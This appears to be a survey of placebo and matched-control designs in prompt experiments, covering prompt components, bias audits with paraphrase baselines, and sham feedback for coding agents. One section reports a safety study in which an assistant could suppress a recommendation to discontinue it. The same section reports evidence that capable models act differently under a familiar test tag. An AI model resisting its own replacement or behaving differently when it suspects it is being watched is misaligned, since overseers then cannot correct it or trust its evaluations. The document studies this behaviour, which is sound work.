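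Size does not fully explain which models follow reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters that had gained little from correct labels, and both learned reversed ones on some tasks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn a reversal. On two sentiment tests, 51.6 and 52.6 per cent of predictions matched the reversed labels, about what random guessing would produce. The paper's "semantic override rate" of zero is uninformative because it counts predictions that match both the true and the reversed label, which is impossible with only two labels.

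The effect of shuffling labels also depends on the type of task. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of example recordings given to models that process audio. The models still followed the required answer format. Their speech transcription got worse, but their performance on tasks with only two or four possible answers largely did not, presumably because a model can learn a short list of options from the labels alone.

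*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) extends the reversal test by separately varying the labels in the examples and in the written definitions, so that the two can conflict. It also compares the language model with a simple program that copies the labels of the most similar examples. If the program does as well as the model, the model's performance is not evidence that it learned anything from the examples beyond which labels to copy.

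### A prompt whose structure did harm

Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, propose a protocol for testing the parts of a prompt the way one would test the parts of a medical treatment. They fix the prompts, hypotheses and decision rules in advance, run the trials in random order and score the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. In their first demonstration, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 optician-style charts of 61 letter Es and asked which way each letter faced. The supposed active ingredient was a decoding rule for working out each letter's direction from its shape. Another component limited how freely the model could reason before it answered.

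| Arm | Decoding rule | Restriction on reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full prompt | present | present | 98.6% |
| B: matched placebo | absent | present | 50.1% |
| C: minimal prompt | absent | absent | 74.8% |
| D: neither component | absent | absent | varied with the direction of the letters |
| E: rule only | present | absent | within 2.3 points of A |

Arm D differs from C because it keeps the task description and layout of the full prompt. The placebo, arm B, scored 24.7 points below the minimal prompt, so the form effect was negative. The total effect of the full prompt splits as follows:

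98.6 − 74.8 = (98.6 − 50.1) + (50.1 − 74.8), or 23.8 = 48.5 − 24.7

The 48.5-point difference between the full prompt and the placebo measures what the rule contributes within this structure, which matters to someone who wants to know whether the rule works or is considering deleting it from the full prompt. The 23.8-point difference measures what a developer gains by replacing the minimal prompt with the full one. About half of the rule's measured effect comes from repairing damage done by the surrounding structure. A developer who compared only the full and minimal prompts would not discover that damage. If they compared only the full prompt and the placebo, they would expect about twice the gain they would actually get from replacing the minimal prompt.

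No arm added the rule to the minimal prompt. The rule could not have gained 48.5 points there, because the minimal prompt already scored 74.8 per cent, so additivity must fail in percentage points. It might hold on the odds scale. The rule multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 70, and the same factor would raise the minimal prompt's score to 99.5 per cent. A minimal prompt with the rule might therefore have performed as well as the full prompt with much less text.

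Hu and colleagues call the rule the "sole measurable active component". They crossed only the rule and the restriction on reasoning, so that conclusion does not cover the task description and layout, which might help or hinder the rule.

The errors under the placebo also follow a pattern that the average does not show. In arm B, 63 per cent of the wrong answers gave the direction as "right", the way a normal E faces. The model read some charts almost perfectly and failed badly on others, so the size of the content effect depends on which charts the experimenter includes. In the comparison of arms E and D, the rule added 85.2 points on charts of left-facing letters, 46.7 on upward-facing ones and 90.0 on downward-facing ones. Charts of right-facing letters leave much less room for improvement, because a model that always answers "right" gets them all correct.

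It is unclear why the structure did harm. Hu and colleagues suggest that it suppressed rough strategies that the minimal prompt left available. The restriction on reasoning is an obvious possible cause, but removing it from the placebo helped on one kind of chart and hurt on another, and the model still preferred "right". The study used only one model, so another might react differently to the same structure.

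The second demonstration used 16 mammogram images, each shown in four orientations. The full prompt scored 73.4 per cent and the placebo 59.4, a difference of 14.1 points when calculated from the unrounded scores. Hu and colleagues had required a difference of at least 15 points and a confidence interval entirely above zero. The interval ran from −3.1 to 29.7, so the result met neither condition. A later analysis that accounted for differences between the stimuli gave a narrower interval, from 3.5 to 24.6, but Hu and colleagues had not planned it in advance. They also note that the effective sample size is closer to 16 than to 64.

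The mammogram result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one. A smaller benefit than for the letters would make sense, because the letter rule is purely geometric, whereas the mammogram rule requires the model to find the chest wall and the nipple first. The restriction on reasoning may also matter for some images. Removing it from the full prompt cut accuracy on downward-facing images from 62.5 to 37.5 per cent, a difference of four answers out of 16. Hu and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis for a larger study.

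They estimate that a minimal run of the protocol needs about 150 trials and costs about $15. That is enough to detect an effect as large as the one on the letter charts, but not an effect of a few points.

### Headings that worked as well as instructions

The letter task had a rule that a model could apply mechanically, but many prompts ask a model to adopt a general method. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested such a prompt for writing code. The prompt drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their theories instead of confirming them. It told the model to treat its program as a conjecture, design severe tests against it and revise it before answering.

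İşcan compared this full version with three others. One had no added instructions. A labels-only version kept the Popperian section headings but removed the procedure under them. A placebo of roughly equal length gave general programming advice with no Popperian content. Automated tests checked whether each program worked. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, had eight attempts at each of 164 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt at each of 163 problems.

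| Prompt | Small model, best of eight | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 34.8% | 95.1% |
| Headings only | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Full Popperian prompt | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| General advice (placebo) | 54.3% | 96.9% |

All three structured prompts raised the small model's success rate by about 20 to 22 points. The model solved 93 problems with the full prompt and 93 with the headings, though each set included 12 problems that the other did not. The interval for the difference between these two prompts runs from −6.1 to 6.1 points, and the interval for the full prompt minus the placebo runs from −4.3 to 9.2 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the procedure helped, but it does not exclude a modest benefit.

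İşcan attributes the gain to structure. The placebo makes this less certain, because it gave advice on good programming, which is relevant to a programming task. It nearly tied with the full prompt, so the Popperian method was not clearly better than ordinary advice. The headings-only version is better evidence for structure, but it also specified the form of the output. With no added instructions, the small model's first attempt passed only 5.5 per cent of the time, so part of the gain may come from answers that the grading program could read. A breakdown of the failures, which İşcan lists as future work, could settle this.

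The best-of-eight score also differs from what a user would experience, since a user who asks once gets one program and has no test suite to pick the best of eight. On a single attempt, the full prompt raised the small model's rate from 5.5 to 37.2 per cent. İşcan did not measure the headings or the placebo on single attempts, so we cannot tell how much of this larger gain depends on the procedure.

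İşcan chose a very small model because its low starting score left room for improvement. The gain from the headings shows that there was room, but the model may still have been unable to benefit from the procedure. A separate test gives some reason to suspect this. İşcan asked the model to use the Popperian criteria to choose the best of eight programs it had written. Its choices passed 25.6 per cent of the time, against 26.8 per cent for a random pick. A model that cannot apply the criteria to finished programs may also be unable to apply them while writing one.

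The stronger model might have had the ability, but it had almost no room to improve. Without any instructions it failed only 8 of the 163 problems, so even a perfect prompt could have gained no more than 4.9 points, short of the 5 points that İşcan had set as the minimum for a worthwhile improvement. The four conditions proved equivalent within a margin of 5 points, but the small room for improvement made it almost inevitable that any gain would stay within that margin. A fair test of the procedure would need a capable model and problems that it often fails.

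The study also shows how the choice of outcome can create an apparent content effect. In a separate stage, a language model graded the quality of outputs from 0 to 20. The average rose from 4.6 without instructions to 9.1 with headings and 14.4 with the full prompt. İşcan then submitted a dummy output that contained the Popperian labels but no code or procedure, and the grader gave it 10 out of 20 for substance. A placebo without the vocabulary would have scored lower than the full prompt on this measure even if it had produced equally good code.

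### Controls that did better than the treatment

Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, set out to confirm the same author's earlier finding that models seemed to reason better in E-Prime, a version of English without the verb "to be". The proposed explanation was that a model unable to write "the cause is X" has to explain how the cause works. The earlier study had compared E-Prime only with an unconstrained prompt.

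The new study added controls that share progressively more with the treatment. Jehu-Appiah describes them as a hierarchy of passive, attention-matched, similar-form and ingredient-removing controls. Six models answered 130 questions of seven types, four times in each condition.

| Condition | What it shares with E-Prime | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | the general request to reason step by step | 83.0% |
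| Questions about assumptions and alternatives | an elaborate additional instruction | 87.2% |
| Ban on "to have" | a ban on a common verb | 88.4% |
| Ban on 20 filler words such as "very" and "just" | a ban, but on words with no role in logic | 89.7% |
| E-Prime | | 86.7% |

E-Prime, which bans "to be", scored 3.7 points above the unconstrained prompt but 3.0 points below a ban on filler words such as "very". Jehu-Appiah had predicted that the filler-word ban would have no effect. The result removed the support for the original explanation, that avoiding "to be" improved reasoning, because the filler-word ban should not then have worked better.

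Jehu-Appiah's new explanation is that any constraint pushes a model away from fluent but shallow phrasing. Trivial bans would then work best because the model has to watch its wording constantly but rarely has to rebuild a sentence. Jehu-Appiah acknowledges forming this hypothesis after seeing the results. Another control could test it by using an equally long instruction that gives the model nothing to monitor.

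The ranking of the conditions is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper says the four treatments rank in "perfect inverse order" of their theoretical depth, but it places the ban on "to have" deeper than the questions about assumptions, and the ban scored higher. Results also varied greatly between models. The filler-word ban raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.8 to 83.1 per cent but lowered GPT-4o mini from 84.0 to 82.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 182 scored answers in the unconstrained condition, while every other model had more than 500. If each model counts equally, the questions about assumptions fall below E-Prime, averaging 82.6 per cent against 84.1.

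The E-Prime figure includes only the 1,469 answers that obeyed the ban at the first attempt, compared with 2,740 answers for the unconstrained baseline. If models broke the ban more often on hard questions, this selection makes E-Prime look better than it should. According to the paper's appendix, the baseline prompt asked for "clear, natural English" and for accuracy and thoroughness, so some of the differences from the baseline might come from those instructions.

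Some prompts have effects that a placebo does not fully reproduce. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a reminder meant to stop models from seeing relationships that the data do not support. The reminder changed the activity of features inside the models, and a placeholder of about the same length produced smaller or inconsistent changes. This suggests that the reminder's content affected the models' internal processing, though not necessarily their answers. In two tasks, the placeholder asked the model to consider both groups, which might itself reduce the bias. If so, the comparison understates the reminder's effect.

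### Varying twelve features at once

Safety studies often measure a model's actions instead of whether its answers are correct. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) examined unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system takes on its own and people would disapprove of. In one scenario, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. The study, led by the UK AI Security Institute, covered 23 models, 11 scenarios and 628,653 runs.

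Instead of constructing a placebo for one feature, Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features independently. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the AI or a conflict between its goals and those of the company. The other six included instructions to consult humans, the date and the amount of irrelevant material. They chose the features of each run at random and fitted a logistic regression:

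odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, b sets the starting level for a model in a scenario, and each c measures how much one feature shifts the log odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2, and a rate of 33 per cent to 50. Because the features vary independently, the runs with and without a threat contain on average the same mix of everything else. The same set of runs can therefore be used to make this comparison for every feature.

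Goal instructions, goal conflicts, explicit warnings against misaligned actions and instructions about independence had the largest effects. Strategic and other features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and hardly changed it in Google's. Filler in a placebo may therefore bias different models in different directions.

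The prompt told models to write their reasoning between tags, and the tag's name, an almost purely formal feature, varied among eight options. Published alignment tests have often used the name "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", and some researchers suspected that models had learned to behave differently when they encountered it. Järviniemi and colleagues found a small effect of this tag in the most capable quarter of the models and interpret it as evidence for the suspicion. The evidence is weak because eight tags in four groups of models give 32 estimates, of which only a couple were clearly different from zero, and chance alone would produce one or two. It is somewhat stronger because researchers had suspected this particular tag before the study. Even a reliable effect would not show that the name works by making the model suspect a test.

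The size of an effect also depends on the scenarios. Recent Claude models reacted strongly to goal conflict, mainly in one scenario where a user asked the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase. The models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour but may have been sensible. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded the four most ambiguous scenarios, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

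Models rarely misbehaved in the first versions of the scenarios, so Järviniemi and colleagues revised the scenarios until the models did. The final scenarios are therefore not a random sample of situations. If a scenario had been revised with the threat always in place, removing the threat afterwards would exaggerate its effect. The researchers reduced this risk by testing each revision on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. This does more to protect comparisons between features than predictions about ordinary use.

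### What each design can show

An experimenter who uses a single placebo measures the combined effect of everything removed, in one surrounding text. If İşcan's full prompt had outperformed the headings alone, the improvement could have come from the procedure, the severity formula or the additional length. Knowing the combined effect is often enough for a developer deciding whether to keep a whole block of text.

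A dismantling study removes parts of a prompt one at a time and shows whether each is needed, given what remains. It can miss parts that substitute for each other, such as two warnings when either alone is enough to stop an agent from deleting files. It can also miss a part that matters only when another is absent, as the restriction on reasoning did on the letter charts.

A full factorial design tests every combination, so it can detect such interactions. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses one to study how a system-prompt setting and four manipulative elements in the user's message affect deference and factual accuracy. These five elements, each present or absent, give 32 prompts. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) also runs every combination, and allows several alternative texts at each position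 in the prompt. The number of prompts doubles with each optional component, so 15 components would give 32,768 prompts.

*TCARD* (2026) reduces the number of tests by using a carefully chosen subset of prompts. Each prompt contains exactly three of 15 components, and the design uses 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Keeping the number of components constant also limits differences in length. Because every prompt contains components, the design can rank them against one another but cannot show whether any of them beats a bare baseline. The 21 results are also too few to separate the 105 possible interactions between pairs.

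Järviniemi and colleagues sampled at random from about 7.4 million combinations. Their regression assumes that effects add on the log-odds scale, so a threat multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the other features are. They looked for a few interactions involving whether the action would succeed and found none that were significant. They did not pursue others, which they expected to be small. The letter charts show that an average effect can be near zero when a feature has opposite effects in different conditions, so a small average in the regression does not prove that a feature is harmless in every condition.

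Factorial designs also usually compare a component with nothing, which mixes the effect of its content with the effects of its length and presence. Experimenters can separate these effects by giving each important component three settings: the real text, a matched filler and no text. For Hu and colleagues' decoding rule, crossing these settings with the minimal and the full structure would require six prompts. Comparing the results would show whether the rule works without the structure, and whether replacing the rule with filler does as much harm as removing it.

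## Experiments that use rewording as the comparison

Counterfactual prompting tests whether a fact in the prompt influences a model's answer. The experimenter changes only that fact and checks whether the answer changes. The method resembles audit studies of discrimination, such as those that send employers applications differing only in the applicant's race. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Claude 2.0, using 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varying the person's stated age, race and gender. The model was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white than a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to favour people over 60.

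Such an edit is a compound treatment because it changes the prompt's wording as well as the fact, and wording alone can have large effects. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites earlier work in which simple formatting changes moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show that a count of changed answers can mislead without a comparison. They took 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam dataset, leaving out those where gender was clinically relevant, and swapped the patient's gender. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of the questions (the flip rate). When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, the flip rate was 14.1 per cent. The paraphrase serves as a matched placebo because it changes the wording but keeps the facts. On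 this measure, the content effect of gender was the difference between the two rates, 0.8 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

In a 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the flip rate was 7.4 per cent for the gender swap and 6.0 per cent for the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038).

### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

A fair comparison needs a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues first measure the edit by dividing the number of tokens it inserts, deletes or replaces by the number in the original. In one question, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the question's 58 tokens, or 1.7 per cent.

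GPT-5.2 then writes a paraphrase that changes a similar share of tokens, with up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. For the question about sneezing, it replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of the ache.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a paraphrase needs to match the edit in size by paraphrasing patient descriptions more and more heavily. As the target share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 per cent, the flip rate of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 6 to 14 per cent on one question and from 5 to 13 per cent on another. A heavy paraphrase could therefore hide the effect of a small edit, and a light one could make a large edit look more important than it is.

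*ACE-Align* (2026) changed the education of an imagined survey respondent and compared the effect with that of very light placebo edits, which relabelled "Respondent A" as "Respondent B" or changed the initial of a name. Changing the education shifted the answers much more, so the model did not react equally to every edit. However, rewording the phrase about education would have been a more demanding comparison.

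### Shifts that leave the answer unchanged

The flip rate misses any change in a model's probabilities that is too small to change its answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the model's probabilities before and after each edit. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)]

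The sum is over the possible answers k. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent probability to "yes" when asked whether a patient can recover at home, and 60 per cent after a gender swap. Its most likely answer is "yes" both times, so the flip rate does not register the change. The average probability of "yes" is 75 per cent, and the divergence is

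KL(P‖M) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.105

KL(Q‖M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.078

JSD ≈ (0.105 + 0.078)/2 ≈ 0.091

If a paraphrase of the same prompt lowers the probability of "yes" only to 80 per cent, its divergence from the original is about 0.014. The paired difference for this prompt is 0.091 − 0.014 = 0.077. Yang and colleagues calculate this difference for every prompt and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average is above zero.

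In their simulations, the JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed. But it requires the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models often do not provide.

### What the re-analyses found

Yang and colleagues checked the procedure with two controls. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87 per cent of cases for an 8-billion-parameter model and 96 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter one, far more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was just under the usual significance threshold (p = 0.046). The larger model showed little effect. These controls show that the procedure can detect a very large effect and rarely reports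 one that isn't there. The evidence that it can detect moderate effects comes from the simulations.

They then re-examined a study of medical advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had edited patient descriptions by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or adding colourful language such as "wow". Models and medical students judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed further resources such as tests. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than the humans.

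Yang and colleagues repeated the model part with 100 descriptions, two Llama 3.1 models and matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model. The five measures draw on the same model's responses, so counting combinations of edit, question and model is more informative. Two of these 24 combinations showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and neither involved gender.

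On the question about managing at home, the flip rate was 17 points higher for colourful language than for the paraphrase. Part of this gap may arise because colourful edits often changed more text than GPT-5.2 could match when paraphrasing, although half of the paraphrases reached at least 97 per cent of their target.

This re-analysis does not directly contradict the comparison with humans, since models could be more sensitive than medical students to every kind of rewording. But that comparison has a separate weakness, because Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by mutual information, which is how well the answer to the original description predicts the answer to the edited one. A model that always answers "yes" is perfectly stable but has a mutual information of zero. The models in the original study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further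 resources, so their low scores may be partly due to one-sided answers.

The method did find a gender effect in occupational biographies. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They swapped the gender and fitted the regression

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the log-odds of "professor" for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models. Because equal numbers of biographies changed in each direction, any shift that editing caused regardless of direction would cancel out.

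A fall of 0.5 in the log-odds would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 per cent if a model were evenly split between the two professions. The models were usually far more certain, so few answers changed. For the larger model, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for the paraphrase. A gender effect of this size matters little for clear biographies but could matter in a task with many borderline cases.

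Finally, Yang and colleagues tested the two Llama models on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions by Tamkin and colleagues. They compared 14 descriptions of a person with the description of a 60-year-old white man. On the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50 to 73 per cent. But none of the 14 contrasts produced a significantly larger divergence than the paraphrase on either model. Yang and colleagues note that this does not contradict the original result, which concerned Claude 2.0.

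### Repeated runs, fixed sentences and paraphrases

An answer can also change after an edit because of random sampling, which makes a model answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that compares the outputs after an edit with this variation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the variation by repeatedly giving six models the same 16 invented medical cases. Two runs disagreed about a yes-or-no action in 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

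Another possible reference is a fixed irrelevant sentence. In the medical experiment, Yang and colleagues added "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of each description. Adding a sentence is easy, but it changes far less text than a colourful rewrite. The sentence also may not be entirely irrelevant, since a patient with family support might be safer at home.

| Reference | Change to the original prompt | What a larger effect of the edit suggests |
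|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | None | The edit changed the model's answers |
| Fixed sentence | The same short addition every time | The edit matters more than a minor addition |
| Matched paraphrase | A similar share of tokens, with the same meaning | The edited fact or style matters more than rewording |

The choice of reference made a large difference in the medical experiment. The effect of the edit exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but it exceeded the effect of paraphrasing in only 2 of those 14. The other 12 included the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Swapping the gender changed that model's answers, but perhaps no more than other small changes to the text would have.

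The change of reference explains only part of the fall from 14 to 2. The sampling test used ten answers to each prompt, whereas the paraphrase tests used the model's probabilities or a majority vote over three answers. The paraphrase tests were also harder to pass, because the edit had to have a larger effect than another edit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these differences but do not estimate how much each contributed.

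### Effects with a consistent direction

The JSD measures how far the probabilities move but ignores the direction. Suppose a model is evenly split on all 70 decisions in DiscrimEval. Describing the person as Black raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 every time, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The average divergence is the same for both changes, so the paired test detects no difference between them, even though the change of race always helps the person and the paraphrases have no effect on average.

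This limits what we can conclude from the result of 0 out of 14. Yang and colleagues used only non-directional tests for DiscrimEval, and an average shift of 1.00 could be compatible with a strong preference. A better test would compare the average signed shift under each description with that under the paraphrase, which may not be zero. When Yang and colleagues used an old model, GPT-2 Large, to replicate a study of racial bias in pain treatment, paraphrasing significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons.

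Rewording can also serve as a robustness check. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their decision prompts in several styles, including first person, bullet points, emotional language and text with typing errors. The size of the bias varied, but its direction was largely the same in every style, which suggests that the bias did not come only from the wording of the original prompts. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) similarly reports that when models rated texts, irrelevant facts in the prompt sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic facts did, but the demographic facts changed them more systematically.

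Bellibatlu and colleagues show mathematically why the flip rate is poor at detecting a consistent effect. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that a model recommends an action for two versions of a patient. The expected flip rate between one run on each version is

½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The first term is the average rate at which each version disagrees with itself on repeated runs. The difference between the two patients' recommendation rates adds only its square. If the model recommends a painkiller in 50 per cent of runs for a man and 60 per cent for an otherwise identical woman, the expected flip rate between them is 50 per cent. Two runs for the man also disagree 50 per cent of the time, so the flip rate does not show the difference. The direction of the disagreements does show it, because only the woman gets the painkiller in 30 per cent of pairs and only the man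 in 20 per cent.

Real audits also show that a model can often change its answer without consistently disadvantaging one group. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models rate the urgency of more than 9,000 emergency cases, each in a male and a female version. Nemotron-3-Super gave different ratings in 43.8 per cent of pairs, the highest rate of the five, but rated the man as less urgent only slightly more often than the woman. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man.

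The versions in that study differed in both the patient's name and stated gender. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.57. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was 1.34 with both changes and 1.00 with gender alone. A signed test therefore shows who an edit disadvantages, but further comparisons are needed to find which part of the edit is responsible.

### Objections to the paraphrase test

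A paraphrase may change the meaning it is supposed to preserve. In a medical question, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" could suggest a more serious symptom, which would justify a different answer. The gender swap would then need a larger effect than a paraphrase that also changes some medical content. Yang and colleagues note that this makes their test conservative. A conservative test strengthens the positive finding for colourful language but weakens the negative findings for gender.

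The re-analyses also used small samples, of 100 patient descriptions and 70 decisions, so a null result does not rule out real effects. Effects smaller than the ordinary response to rewording are particularly hard to detect. Suppose rewording typically moves the log-odds by 1 in either direction, and gender typically adds an independent shift of 0.5. The combined movement is then about √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, only 12 per cent more than for rewording alone.

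A more basic objection is that an effect can be unfair even if it is no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that rank CVs for job adverts. When they replaced a name with one that suggested a different race or gender, an average of 46 per cent of the top five CVs dropped out of the top five. Replacing a name with another from the same group had a similar effect. With one model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73 per cent of the top five.

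Seshadri and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent bias may come from general brittleness, but that this does not change its discriminatory impact. An applicant who loses a place because of a name change is no better off if a formatting change could have had the same effect. The direction of the changes also supports the concern about discrimination. With the same model that was sensitive to line breaks, changing a male name to a female one pushed out 63 per cent of the top five CVs, while the reverse change pushed out 28 per cent.

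Comparing with paraphrases still helps in choosing a remedy. If a model reacts erratically to any rewording, averaging its scores over several versions of a CV may make the ranking more stable. But if the model consistently scores women lower, averaging over paraphrases that keep the female name will preserve the disadvantage.

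## Sham feedback and sham tools in agent tasks

A coding agent usually works in a loop. The model writes a program and the agent software tests it. If a test fails, the software puts the failed program and the error message into the model's input and asks for another try. Researchers call this self-repair. When a later version passes, the obvious explanation is that the model used the error message to correct its mistake.

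The later version might also have passed without the error message. Because outputs are sampled randomly, a model may fail a task on one attempt and pass on the next. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 5 per cent, this probability is 5 per cent for one attempt and about 19 per cent for four. A researcher who compared four attempts with feedback against one without would find a large gain even if the feedback was useless.

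İşcan caught an error of this kind in *Form, Not Content?*, the July 2026 study of code repair. A program that chose between sampling settings had 12 attempts per task, while the fixed settings it was compared with had only 8. The program's best score per task, measured as the share of tests passed, was 6.0 percentage points higher. With 8 attempts each, the difference was 2.2 points and no longer significant (p = 0.20).

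### Separating the parts of a feedback message

A month earlier, İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, had examined the components of the feedback message. The study used three code-writing models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-task pairs for which all eight earlier attempts had failed. Each pair got four new attempts under each of five prompts. A pair counted as solved if at least one program passed both the public tests, whose failures could appear in the feedback, and hidden tests, whose failures never appeared there.

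| Added to the task description | Pairs solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Failed program and real errors | 26 |
| Real errors only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The real errors were up to six public test cases that the program had failed. The generic bullet points were the matched placebo. They followed the same failed program and matched the real errors in number and layout, but contained only general statements about requirements.

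Attempts given real errors solved 15 more pairs than attempts given this placebo, a content effect of 5.2 percentage points (interval 1.7 to 8.8). Fresh attempts also solved 15 more than the placebo, so the form effect was −15 pairs and the total effect was zero. As with the decoding rule for the letter charts, the content offset the harm from the rest of the prompt, but here it added no further gain. Real errors and fresh attempts each solved 20 pairs that the other did not, so the tie does not show that the two methods are interchangeable.

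The errors-only prompt approximates content without form, so it allows a rough test of whether the effects of content and form are additive. When the prompt included the failed program, adding the errors raised the number of solved pairs from 11 to 26. Without the program, adding the errors was associated with a fall from 26 to 15. The fall is less certain than the rise, but the effect of content clearly depended on whether the program was in the prompt. A list of failed test cases may be hard to use without the program that failed them.

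To find which part of the form was harmful, İşcan added a sixth prompt, which contained the task and the request for a corrected solution but no program. Attempts with this prompt solved 23 pairs, compared with 26 for fresh attempts and 8 when the prompt included the failed program. The program therefore seems to have caused the harm, although it also made the prompt about 800 characters longer. Anchoring, in which new attempts stay close to the wrong program, may explain this, but the experiment did not measure it.

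After the first attempt, the model's own output begins to affect its input. To keep the placebo matched, İşcan also put the same failed program into the real-error prompt and the placebo prompt in every round. That program came from the errors-only run, so, unlike in ordinary use, the model was not always repairing its own latest program.

Further data gave less support to the content effect. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, three were solved only with the placebo and one only with real errors. İşcan then ran a non-preregistered follow-up on 69 pairs in which an earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests. Real errors had looked especially useful for such near misses in the original data, but in the follow-up only one more pair was solved with them than with the placebo (p = 0.50).

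### Placebos for prompts and for weights

The July study tested whether a system could learn from errors and use what it had learned to guide repair. It tried learning through the prompt and through the weights, using the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and the same 40 tasks for both. The model had failed all 40 in the attempts used to select them.

On the prompt route, a controller used the errors to choose among six repair strategies and updated its choices during the run. On the weight route, İşcan trained an adapter on 1,964 examples that paired a task and a failing program with the resulting error. İşcan trained a placebo adapter on the same errors, each assigned to the wrong task. Every condition had four attempts per task.

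| Route | Condition | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Real errors | 10 |
| Prompt | Content-free message | 12 |
| Prompt | Errors from another task | 8 |
| Prompt | Baseline | 7 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on true pairs | 8 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on scrambled pairs | 10 |
| Weights | No adapter | 8 |

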